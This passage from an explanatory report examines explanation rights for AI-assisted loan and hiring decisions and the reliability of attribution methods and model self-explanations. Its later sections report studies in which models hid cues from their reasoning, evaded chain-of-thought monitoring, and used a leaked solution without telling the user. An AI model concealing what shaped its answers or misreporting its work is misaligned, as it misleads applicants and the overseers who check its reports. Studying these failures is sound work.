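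The bank can easily write some of them. It knows what the system is for, which documents the model receives and what the model is instructed to look for, and it can measure accuracy on past applications. If it keeps good records, it also has the exact file, the model version and the text of each answer. But it lacks evidence of how the contents of the file led to the answer. It can see that the applicant's letter went in and that "unstable employment" came out, but not whether the paragraph about the illness led to that answer.

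The company that made the model has the network's internal numbers, but these don't amount to an explanation. Nobody there has examined the decision to refuse this applicant, and none of the documents described so far requires anyone to.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and strengthened the duty to help by rewriting parts of Article 25, which deals with companies along the supply chain. When somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now make technical documentation available, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. But the provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that others may not change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a supplier's terms could therefore remove these duties towards a bank that makes the change anyway.

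A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". This is promising for the bank because the help no longer has to be a standard document. But if the state of the art does not include a reliable way to explain individual refusals, the bank can hardly insist that its supplier provide one.

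A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to update their supplier contracts to reflect these duties. Besides technical documents, a bank would do well to ask for advance notice of model changes and, ideally, continued access to the old version. If the supplier withdraws or changes the model a month after the refusal, the bank can no longer rerun the application on the original model.

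The amendment also added the duties under these two paragraphs to the list of breaches for which companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not on that list, so if a deployer ignores an applicant's request, the penalty will mostly depend on the member state's rules.

### When the right begins

The amendment postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to systems listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirement for instructions in Article 13, the supply-chain duties in Article 25, and the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them.

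The amendment neither changed nor postponed Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the general date of August 2, 2026 appears to apply. Taken literally, the right to an explanation has been in force for several months. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. One could equally argue that the reference to the annex is clear enough by itself or that no system listed there is legally high-risk yet.

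A transitional rule in Article 111(2) makes the choice less important. Under the amended rule, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date of December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system in use today was on the market before then. If such a system is not yet high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it, and if it is, the transitional rule appears to exempt the bank that uses it. Either way, an applicant refused this year would struggle to enforce the right to an explanation.

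The same rule could delay the right well beyond 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the cut-off for existing systems moved with the new deadline. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged could stay exempt indefinitely, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank using a commercial language model may lose the exemption sooner, because suppliers retire old models. Replacing the model could well count as a significant change in design, but the Act does not make this clear.

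Neither the Commission nor the lawyers have settled when Article 86 starts to apply. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's page on the provision, gives the amended text and a summary but no date. In February 2025, before the amendment, Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date for Article 86(1). A&O Shearman and the Future of Privacy Forum both give the same start date for everything not postponed, which would include Article 86, but neither names the article.

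Courts have already sent questions about Article 86 to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a dispute between a phone company and a customer, a court in Sofia asked whether consumers may learn which algorithm calculates their invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code. A second case, C-245/25, includes a question, quoted by EU Law Radar, about whether the right is satisfied if an expert has checked the result using professional skill and experience. Such a check would confirm at most that the result is plausible, without showing how the system reached it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. An ordinary phone bill also does not seem to fit anywhere in Annex III.

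### Is the new right worth having?

The consumer organisation BEUC had campaigned for the article. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls explanation an essential right, since people who don't know why they were refused cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. Hospes and colleagues also see the article as a real gain. The Act's rules on transparency and human oversight do not oblige a deployer to explain anything to the person affected, though critics had argued that these rules made a separate right unnecessary.

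Others are less impressed with the right to explanation in Article 86. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes the right but expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. *The Right to Explanation* finds structural weaknesses in the article, particularly in enforceability and accountability. Kaminski and Malgieri (2026) devote a chapter to the right in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act*; both had earlier argued that the GDPR gives people meaningful rights to explanation.

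The right's narrow scope matters less if the cases it still covers are common. If employers and public authorities use language models mostly to support decisions, as British financial firms do with AI agents, a right that covers human decisions based on AI output applies to many people whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect. Many of them may never hear of it, however. Under Recital 93, deployers should tell people about the right, but the corresponding duty has been postponed until December 2027.

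*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) raises the more basic objection that such rights are reassuring but misleading. A legal explanation is supposed to show what caused a decision and why it was justified, and most modern machine learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. Counterfactual explanations don't solve this problem, because they only describe how the output varies with the input. The paper accepts that explanations can help people audit a system, but argues that they are not a sufficient legal basis for holding anyone accountable.

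Suppose the bank could prove that the sentence about the illness had turned an approval into a refusal. This would faithfully explain the refusal without justifying it. That objection is persuasive against anyone who thinks that explaining a refusal makes it legitimate. It has less force against an applicant who wants the explanation for a more practical reason, to find out whether the refusal was illegitimate. The bank chose to rely on the model, so it can reasonably be expected to defend the result or withdraw it.

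### California and Colorado

US federal law gives rejected job applicants no general equivalent of the adverse action notice. California and Colorado have broader laws, and January 1, 2027 is an important date in both states.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are regulations under its consumer privacy act. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply by January 1. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but the privacy act exempts personal information that is subject to the federal financial privacy law. That exemption would normally cover our applicant's loan file at a bank, so the applicant would have to rely on the federal adverse action notice. The California rules would help the same person more with a job application at a large company.

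Before using the technology, the employer must tell candidates which categories of personal information affect its output. Afterwards, a candidate can ask about the logic, and the answer must let them understand how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them. The employer can choose whether to include the parameters that generated the output, and can withhold trade secrets. The privacy act separately lets people correct inaccurate personal information. Candidates can also opt out of the technology in some cases, or else appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

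So California does not strictly require attribution. A ranked list of factors would be an obvious start, but the rules call for an account of how the data led to the output, which a list of each factor's share does not give. Taking "parameters" literally would not help either, since a language model's parameters are the same for every candidate.

The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply to an employer if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Article 86, by contrast, is most useful when a person does make the decision. A recruiter who takes the output "reject: unstable employment" as the model's real reason may be mistaken, and if so, it is doubtful that they meet the requirement to know how to interpret the output.

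Colorado's 2024 act was closer to federal credit law. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the principal reasons, how and to what degree the AI system had contributed, and the types and sources of data it had processed. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. US lenders already use attribution to meet a "principal reasons" requirement, so employers and landlords would probably have bought the same kind of tool.

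That version never took effect. The amended law applies from January 1, 2027. It appears to move away from principal reasons towards a plain-language account of the decision and the technology's role in it, while keeping the rights to correct data and to seek human review. The attorney general's rules fill in the details. If describing the technology's role is enough, an employer could comply largely from its own records, as a European deployer can with the first part of Article 86. A candidate would then learn that a language model read their letter and recommended rejection, but not necessarily which part of the letter counted against them.

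## Applying feature attribution to a language model

A lender could try the attribution methods it already uses on conventional scoring models to find out which part of a letter counted against an applicant. The same mathematics applies, because these methods need only an input with separate parts and a number to explain. With text, the lender has to choose the parts and the number, and decide what to replace a removed part with.

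### Why tokens are not reasons

Suppose the loan applicant's file, including the letter, is 600 tokens long. An attribution method can give each token a share, but a share for "82", "ill" or a comma is not a reason for refusing a loan. The lender has to group the tokens into factors it can name on a notice.

Adding up the shares is only partly satisfactory, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a film review with the phrase "very little positive". Several attribution methods picked out "positive" or words near it and missed the phrase that made the review negative. Similarly, "I am no longer ill" contains every word of "I am ill", so a list of high-scoring words from an applicant's letter could suggest the opposite of what the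 applicant wrote.

The prompt also contains the lender's instructions and may include retrieved documents, such as a policy on gaps in employment. If the policy is to refuse anyone with an unexplained gap of over six months, and the model does not accept the applicant's explanation, the refusal depends on the letter and the policy together. A method that varies only the letter will attribute the refusal entirely to the letter, while one that varies both will divide the attribution between them. Either choice is defensible, but the applicant can change only the letter.

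A language model also has knowledge from its training that appears in no input field. If the file includes an address, the model may associate the street with poverty. Attribution would then give a share to the address without showing that this learned association was what mattered. Such knowledge can also hide the effect of a passage. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attributions for generated biographies by removing the sentences identified as important. Removing them had a limited effect for every attribution method, because the models could write plausible text from memory.

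### The number to explain

If the lender tells the model to answer with one word, the natural number to explain is the log-odds of "approve" over "refuse":

*L* = log [ *P*(approve) / *P*(refuse) ]

At a temperature of 1, *L* equals the difference between the two tokens' scores. For an applicant with a 45% chance of approval and a 55% chance of refusal, *L* is −0.20. If removing the paragraph about the illness raised the chance of approval to 70%, *L* would rise to 0.85, so the effect of including the paragraph would be to lower *L* by 1.05.

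Other measures of the model's output suit other questions. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) measured how close in meaning the model's answer to a shortened prompt was to its original answer. This suits open-ended answers, but two refusals worded differently would count as a change. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the probability of the whole response, including any reasoning. This helps explain why the model wrote a page of text in which the verdict is a single word.

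To calculate *L* directly, the lender needs the token probabilities. If the supplier does not provide them, the lender has to run the same file repeatedly and count the verdicts.

### What each method requires

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The file, once | A weight for each pair of tokens, in every layer | The model's internals |
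| Gradients on token embeddings | The file, and often a blank baseline | A score for each token, usually with a sign | The model's internals |
| Shapley values over tokens | Many copies of the file with different tokens missing | A signed share for each token | The ability to run the model |
| Shapley values over passages | Copies with different passages missing or replaced | A signed share for each passage | The ability to run the model |

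A language model uses attention to mix information between tokens. At each position, the network gives the tokens available to it weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the lists of numbers that represent those tokens. The weights are very easy to read, and researchers used to present them as explanations by highlighting the words with the largest weights.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected to this. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, to classify film reviews, medical notes and other texts. If the attention weights showed which words mattered, they should have agreed with gradients, but on film reviews the rank correlation averaged only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. In one negative review, they moved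 the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the model's score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model, because Jain and Wallace had adjusted them separately for each text. They also argued that attention could be one explanation without being the only one. In one test, they used fixed attention weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 on a standard accuracy measure with the original weights, but 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to attend to different words. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful.

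*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) noted that the debate mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Lenders have more practical reasons to avoid attention weights. After a few layers, the numbers the model computes at the word "illness" also contain information from other parts of the letter, so a large weight there does not show that the illness mattered. The weights are also never negative, so a passage that helped the applicant can look the same as one that hurt the applicant.

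Gradient methods start from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. One pass backwards through the network gives the slope of *L* for every number in those lists, and the method combines the slopes into a score for each token. Integrated gradients averages the slopes at points between a blank baseline and the actual input, which takes more passes, though Huang and Chan used only 16 steps. The points between a blank and the word "illness" do not correspond to any word, so some of the slopes describe how the network responds to inputs that no text could produce. Gradient methods take little compute, but a lender that rents a commercial model cannot use them without the supplier's help.

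Newer versions do better. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested its versions by removing tokens, using six models and two datasets. They significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. The successful versions measure how a token affects the model's whole range of possible next words, or its uncertainty about them. A lender would instead want to know which tokens moved the model from "approve" towards "refuse".

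### What Shapley values cost

Each of the 600 tokens can be present or absent, which gives 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits. *TokenSHAP* (2024) therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of combinations. *TokenShapley* (2025) also calculates values for individual tokens, then adds them up to get a value for a sentence.

Treating whole parts of the file as the units from the start takes far fewer calls to the model. If the lender divides the file into card debt, inquiries, employment, income and the letter, there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and running each one ten times takes 320 calls.

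Suppose the model approves a reference file 90% of the time, so that *L* is 2.20, compared with −0.20 for the applicant. The Shapley values divide the difference of −2.40 among the five parts:

| Part of the file | Share of the difference in *L* |
|---|---|
| Letter | −1.1 |
| Card debt | −0.9 |
| Employment | −0.5 |
| Inquiries | −0.2 |
| Income | +0.3 |

A share of −1.1 means that the letter cut the odds of approval by about two-thirds, on average over all the orders in which the parts could change.

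The lender should store the average result for each combination and reuse it. Naudot and colleagues show that if the software reruns the model each time a combination comes up in the calculation, the shares may not add up to the total. Rerunning the model also takes more calls, 1,600 instead of 320 in this example. However, Naudot and colleagues warn that stored results can make the model look less random than it is.

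Ten runs also leave considerable uncertainty. If the lender explains the approval rate rather than *L*, each part's share has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points from chance alone, so a second calculation could easily reverse the order of two parts with similar shares. If the model gives its verdict immediately and the supplier provides token probabilities, the lender can avoid almost all of this noise with only 32 calls.

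Leaving out one part at a time takes even less computation, with just six combinations. But if the letter and the employment record both mention the gap in work, taking out either one leaves the other, and both may get a share of zero. Naudot and colleagues compared the methods by asking OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to name a disease from between four and ten symptoms. The agreement between leaving out one symptom at a time and full Shapley values varied a lot. Full Shapley values with stored results were the most stable.

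### Files that nobody would submit

The 32 combinations include a file containing only a letter and another containing only credit inquiries. No applicant would submit either, and the lender's instructions probably don't cover them. If the model refuses such a file because it is incomplete, the refusal reveals little about how card debt affects a real application.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace this kind of problem to training, since developers do not normally train a model so that explanations of it will be valid. They trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on text with randomly masked tokens so that it learned a way to represent missing information. A lender whose existing model was not trained this way has to replace the missing tokens with something else. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026),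 a missing token can take any other value in the vocabulary.

For a named item such as card utilisation, the lender can substitute a reference value, such as 30% instead of 82%. The letter has no such reference value. The lender could replace it with "no letter supplied", since some real files have no letter, but the attribution would then measure the letter's effect against having no letter. Mentioning an illness may have helped the applicant compared with leaving the gap unexplained, and the letter would then get a positive share. But the illness may have caused the refusal if the comparison is a letter that explained the same gap by a period of study. A lender that only tried the first comparison would leave the illness off the notice.

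### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually test text attributions for sufficiency, by keeping only the highest-scoring words, and for comprehensiveness, by removing them. Huang and Chan found that some of these tests favour methods that give high scores to many words, and corrected for this. They then compared eight methods against random scores, using two small models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on film reviews, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing.

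When the test kept the highest-scoring words, every method beat random scores on average. When it removed them, three methods did slightly worse than random on one model, and two different methods did so on the other. The advantages over random scores mostly appeared only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text, which is discouraging for a lender trying to find the few phrases that decided a case.

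Attribution is also harder when a model reasons before answering, because the letter may affect the verdict only through the reasoning. Suppose 30% of the influence on the verdict comes directly from the utilisation figure and 70% from a sentence in the model's reasoning, "employment looks unstable". The paragraph about the illness accounts for 90% of the influence on that sentence, and utilisation for 10%. A method that measures only direct influence from the file will attribute the verdict to utilisation alone. Tracing the influence back through the sentence gives the illness 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% and utilisation 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%.

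*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this for every token the model has written. The approach was tested on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in among the necessary ones. With ordinary methods, between 15% and 58% of the necessary sentences received roughly the share of the attribution they should have, depending on the method and model. Tracing through the reasoning improved this measure by 40% on average, though not in every case. The calculation sets negative influences to zero, so it cannot show that something in the file counted in the applicant's favour.

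Liang and colleagues tested seven methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments through a longer text, so the researchers knew which statements it needed. The three methods that only alter the input and observe the output found 30–32% of these statements. The four that use the model's internals found 77–88%, and the team's own method, DeltaTrace, did best. DeltaTrace runs the model on the original prompt and a masked copy, then works backwards through the network to divide the difference in the response's probability among the masked tokens.

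The comparison may exaggerate the problem for a lender without access to the internals, because the researchers kept the model's written response fixed while they altered the input. If the reasoning already mentions the illness, deleting the illness from the letter may hardly affect the verdict that follows. A lender that runs the model from the beginning on each altered file also gets new reasoning, so it measures both the letter's direct effect on the verdict and its effect through the reasoning. This is more expensive, since each of the 320 calls then includes a full chain of thought.

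The same difficulty arises when an AI agent works in several steps, such as fetching a credit report, summarising it and making a recommendation. *Tokengeist* (2026) found that ordinary attribution often stops at an intermediate step. On one set of agent conversations, tracing each step back through its own context identified 87% of the original sources, up from 18%.

These tests have clear right answers, which a credit decision may not have. A borderline refusal could depend slightly on dozens of details, and nobody has a list of those details against which to check an attribution.

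### A test on loan applications

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) applied feature attribution to language models that assess credit. They used about 396,000 loans that the US company LendingClub made between 2007 and 2016, with 21 input features for each. They removed addresses and dates, partly to stop the models from using information about places and economic conditions from their training data.

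LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, was trained on 80% of the loans. Three language models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, received each loan's features as a list of names and values, without any examples, and estimated the probability of repayment. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. LightGBM reached 0.73, Gemma 0.67, Llama 0.65 and Qwen 0.61, while guessing would give 0.5.

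The team then calculated SHAP values for 250 applicants. This took about 440 calls per applicant, or 110,000 for each language model, even though the software sampled only four orders in which to switch the 21 inputs. The researchers listed the average importance of ten inputs. The table below shows how six of them ranked among the ten, where 1 is the most important and "=" marks a tie.

| Input feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
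|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade (A to G) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6= |
| Annual income | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Interest rate | 4 | 5= | 2 | 4= |
| Card utilisation | 6= | 3 | 8 | 4= |
| Length of loan | 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

AlMarri and colleagues found that the most important inputs overlapped considerably across the models, but in a different order. Grade was the most important of the ten inputs for all three language models and the least important for LightGBM. Some of this difference may not mean much, because the sub-grade already contains the grade, so models can use the same information while relying on the two inputs in different proportions. The difference is clearer for the length of the loan, which was important for LightGBM but hardly mattered for Gemma or Qwen.

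The direction of a feature's effect also differed between models. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment but lowered those of all three language models. The effect in the language models seems more sensible, though LightGBM predicted repayment better. Each attribution could still be faithful to its own model.

The researchers also asked each language model whether each input would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. The answers often matched the SHAP values. But Gemma's answer for the debt-to-income ratio was negative, while its SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. This test of self-explanations is limited because the researchers asked about inputs in general rather than about a particular applicant. They also used SHAP as the standard without separately checking whether the SHAP values were faithful.

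### How grouped attribution meets the three questions

Grouped attribution is arguably faithful to the model's general behaviour on the applicant's file, provided that the replacement passages are realistic and the lender runs the model often enough. It is less faithful to the run that led to the refusal. If the model approves the same file in 45% of runs, an average over ten runs per combination cannot explain why the applicant's run ended in refusal. DeltaTrace can explain one fixed response, but it needs access to the model's internals.

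The choice of groups determines how specific the explanation is. "Your letter" is too vague for a US notice, so the lender would have to divide the letter further. Splitting it into its three paragraphs would make seven parts in total, which means 128 combinations and 1,280 calls to the model. Even then, a large share for the third paragraph would not show whether the illness, the length of the gap or the way the applicant wrote about them counted against the applicant.

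The applicant can contest the use of the paragraph if they recognise what in it counted against them. Correcting a mistake would be harder. If the model misread a four-month gap as fourteen months, the paragraph would get a large share of the attribution, but the applicant could not tell from that number that the model had misread the gap.

The method works much better if the language model receives only named fields. The lender can then replace each field with a realistic value, as long as it changes linked fields such as balance and utilisation together, and each share of the result belongs to a field it can name on a notice. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025), a Bank of England study, used such a design. It asked GPT-3.5 to answer a household survey as people of different ages, incomes and regions, and gave it separate figures for inflation in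 food, restaurants, energy and other goods. Because the figures were separate, Shapley values could show how each affected the answers, and food prices had a strong influence. The model's training data ended before these price rises, so it could not have recalled them.

However, a lender whose applications contain only named fields could use a conventional scorer such as LightGBM, which predicted repayment better than all three language models in the LendingClub test. The lender could also calculate LightGBM's attributions without paying for hundreds of language-model calls. Newer language models may be more accurate, but their main advantage over LightGBM is that they can read the applicant's letter, the part of the file that grouped attribution handles worst.

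## The reasons a language model gives for itself

Asking the model which part of a letter led to a refusal takes a lender one call instead of hundreds, and gives a reply the applicant can read. But a language model can write a readable explanation for any outcome. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models short scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law, each with a fixed outcome that the models had not decided. Each model had to explain that outcome and then justify the opposite one in the same scenario. The models justified the opposite outcome in all but four cases, which are missing from the results because of technical errors.

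### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought comes before the verdict, and each of its tokens becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the reasoning can affect the outcome. But the applicant's file is still part of the input too, so when the network computes the word "refuse", it can draw directly on the paragraph about the applicant's illness, even if the reasoning discusses only card utilisation. The model might also have refused whatever reasoning it had written.

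If the lender asks the model for reasons after the decision, the answer cannot have affected that decision. The model receives the file, the decision and the request, and writes a likely continuation. An outsider who knew only that the lender had refused the loan could do much the same. If the conversation still contains the chain of thought, the model can summarise it, but the summary is unlikely to be more faithful than the chain of thought itself.

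Suppose the software picks the verdict for our borderline applicant at random, with a 55% chance of refusal. The model might explain a refusal by citing high utilisation, or an approval by citing a steady income. Both explanations would sound reasonable, but probably neither would mention that the verdict was picked at random.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

To catch an omission, researchers have to know something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues therefore added a cue to the prompt that pointed to one answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the positions of the answers to earlier examples. Many later tests follow this method. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the cues systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of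 thought.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the design to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and, when a hint had changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a page of careful-looking reasoning should not especially reassure a lender.

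Young ran a similar test on 12 models, most of them newer, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Source of the hinted answer | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% |
| Automated grading system | 77.7% |
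| Data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |

The hints that looked like cheating appeared in the reasoning most often. In credit decisions, the influences a lender would need to discover, such as an address or an awkward phrase, may appear less often because they look like ordinary parts of the file.

The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and the judge applied a broader standard, so these rates don't show that models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both tests, scored 74.8% in Young's. A different way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

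Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words related to the hints. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that stores only the final answer could therefore lose a reason that the model had written down.

### Information that arrives in a document

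The hints in these tests were part of the question. In a real application, software is more likely to fetch the letter and credit report and pass them to the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters on 15 open models, including some of the largest available. Each cue was a user's preference, such as a political leaning in a conversation about resettling refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

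The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference (*F*) and, among those answers, how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it (*V*). The share of all cases in which the answer followed the preference without such a statement is

*U* = *F* × (1 − *V*)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those come without a statement, *U* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. On every model, *U* was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool. Statements of the decision were also less common in the reasoning when the model had to infer the preference.

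Telling models to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and tools on seven models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often used cues in users' messages without saying so.

The study tested preferences rather than credit factors, and checking whether the reasoning states a decision to tailor the answer is a stricter test than checking whether it mentions the cue. But the reasoning was least complete in a condition similar to one where software retrieves a letter and the model infers from it that the applicant is unreliable.

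### When a chain of thought is informative

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Suppose a model can reliably add up an applicant's 12 debts and compare the total with their income only if it writes out the steps. It then has to use the written subtotals to get the right answer. The review also cites evidence that models often continue reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

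A loan refusal probably doesn't require written reasoning, since a model can produce a decision straight from the file. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, before the model had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint, and did so as accurately as a language model that had read the whole chain of thought. This suggests that a hint can influence a model before it starts writing its reasoning.

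Reports on recent commercial models are mixed. Anthropic described the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described cases in which the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although a tool that translates activations into text suggested that it had already decided. These cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, so they don't show how common the problem is.

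The same document reports a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files. The model used the leaked solution without disclosing this to the user 70.1% of the time, though the sample was small.

In its model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the model through its chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. A lender would not give that instruction, so these findings matter less for credit decisions than the hint tests do.

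Even an incomplete chain of thought can reveal a mistake. If the reasoning mentions a fourteen-month gap in work but the gap in the letter is four months, the lender has found a misreading that an attribution share would not have shown. The lender can then correct the misreading and rerun the application without first working out how much the error mattered.

### Whether explanations help to predict decisions

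Hint tests are designed to detect failures, so an explanation that is incomplete but mostly right gets little credit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explanations help someone predict the model's other decisions. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of high card utilisation, a reader should be better able to predict its decision on a similar applicant with lower utilisation.

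The researchers collected explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including predictions of a person's income and of whether an employee would leave. Five other language models saw a model's answer on the first case and predicted its answer on the second, once with the explanation and once without. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

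(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 30%, because it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information.

However, most of that information did not depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell slightly for every model family, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3 percentage points for the others. An applicant refused a loan by a model might therefore learn nearly as much from an outsider's guess at the reasons as from the model's own explanation.

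Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, in roughly 6–9% of cases for the larger commercial models and up to 15% for the smallest open ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have missed the apparent role of gender.

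In the income task, by contrast, changes in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures they found reflect the difficulty of describing complicated reasoning, not an attempt to hide bias. They also warn that their score is an average, so it does not show whether a particular applicant's explanation is misleading.

### Training for accurate self-report

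Developers may be able to improve on these results. Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations become more faithful over the later stages of training, and suggested using their score as a training target. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar training method.

Such training might teach the model to describe its decisions better, or to make decisions that are easier to describe. Either should be acceptable to a lender, because the law requires a true explanation but allows the decision to be simple.

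In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as loans or holidays, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports. The researchers could check the reports because they had set the weights themselves. A lender could not check a commercial model's reports this way, because nobody has set the weights it uses to assess an applicant's letter.

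### Unequal justifications

A lender that sends applicants a model's own words also has to consider whether everyone gets an equally good explanation. Veldanda's study, published in May, mainly examined this question. It used 80 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a name or another sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations. Software measured their length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading level, among other things.

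The highly significant differences on all eight measures are weaker evidence of a demographic effect than they look. Veldanda tested the size of each difference, ignoring its direction, and that size is above zero whenever two texts differ at all. Swapping one man's name for that of a similar man might also change the wording, and the study describes no such comparison. An average difference of 30 words therefore does not show that demographic group was the cause.

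Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, though this comparison rests on only eight scenarios. The study found no significant difference in length or number of reasons between explanations for racial minorities and those for white people.

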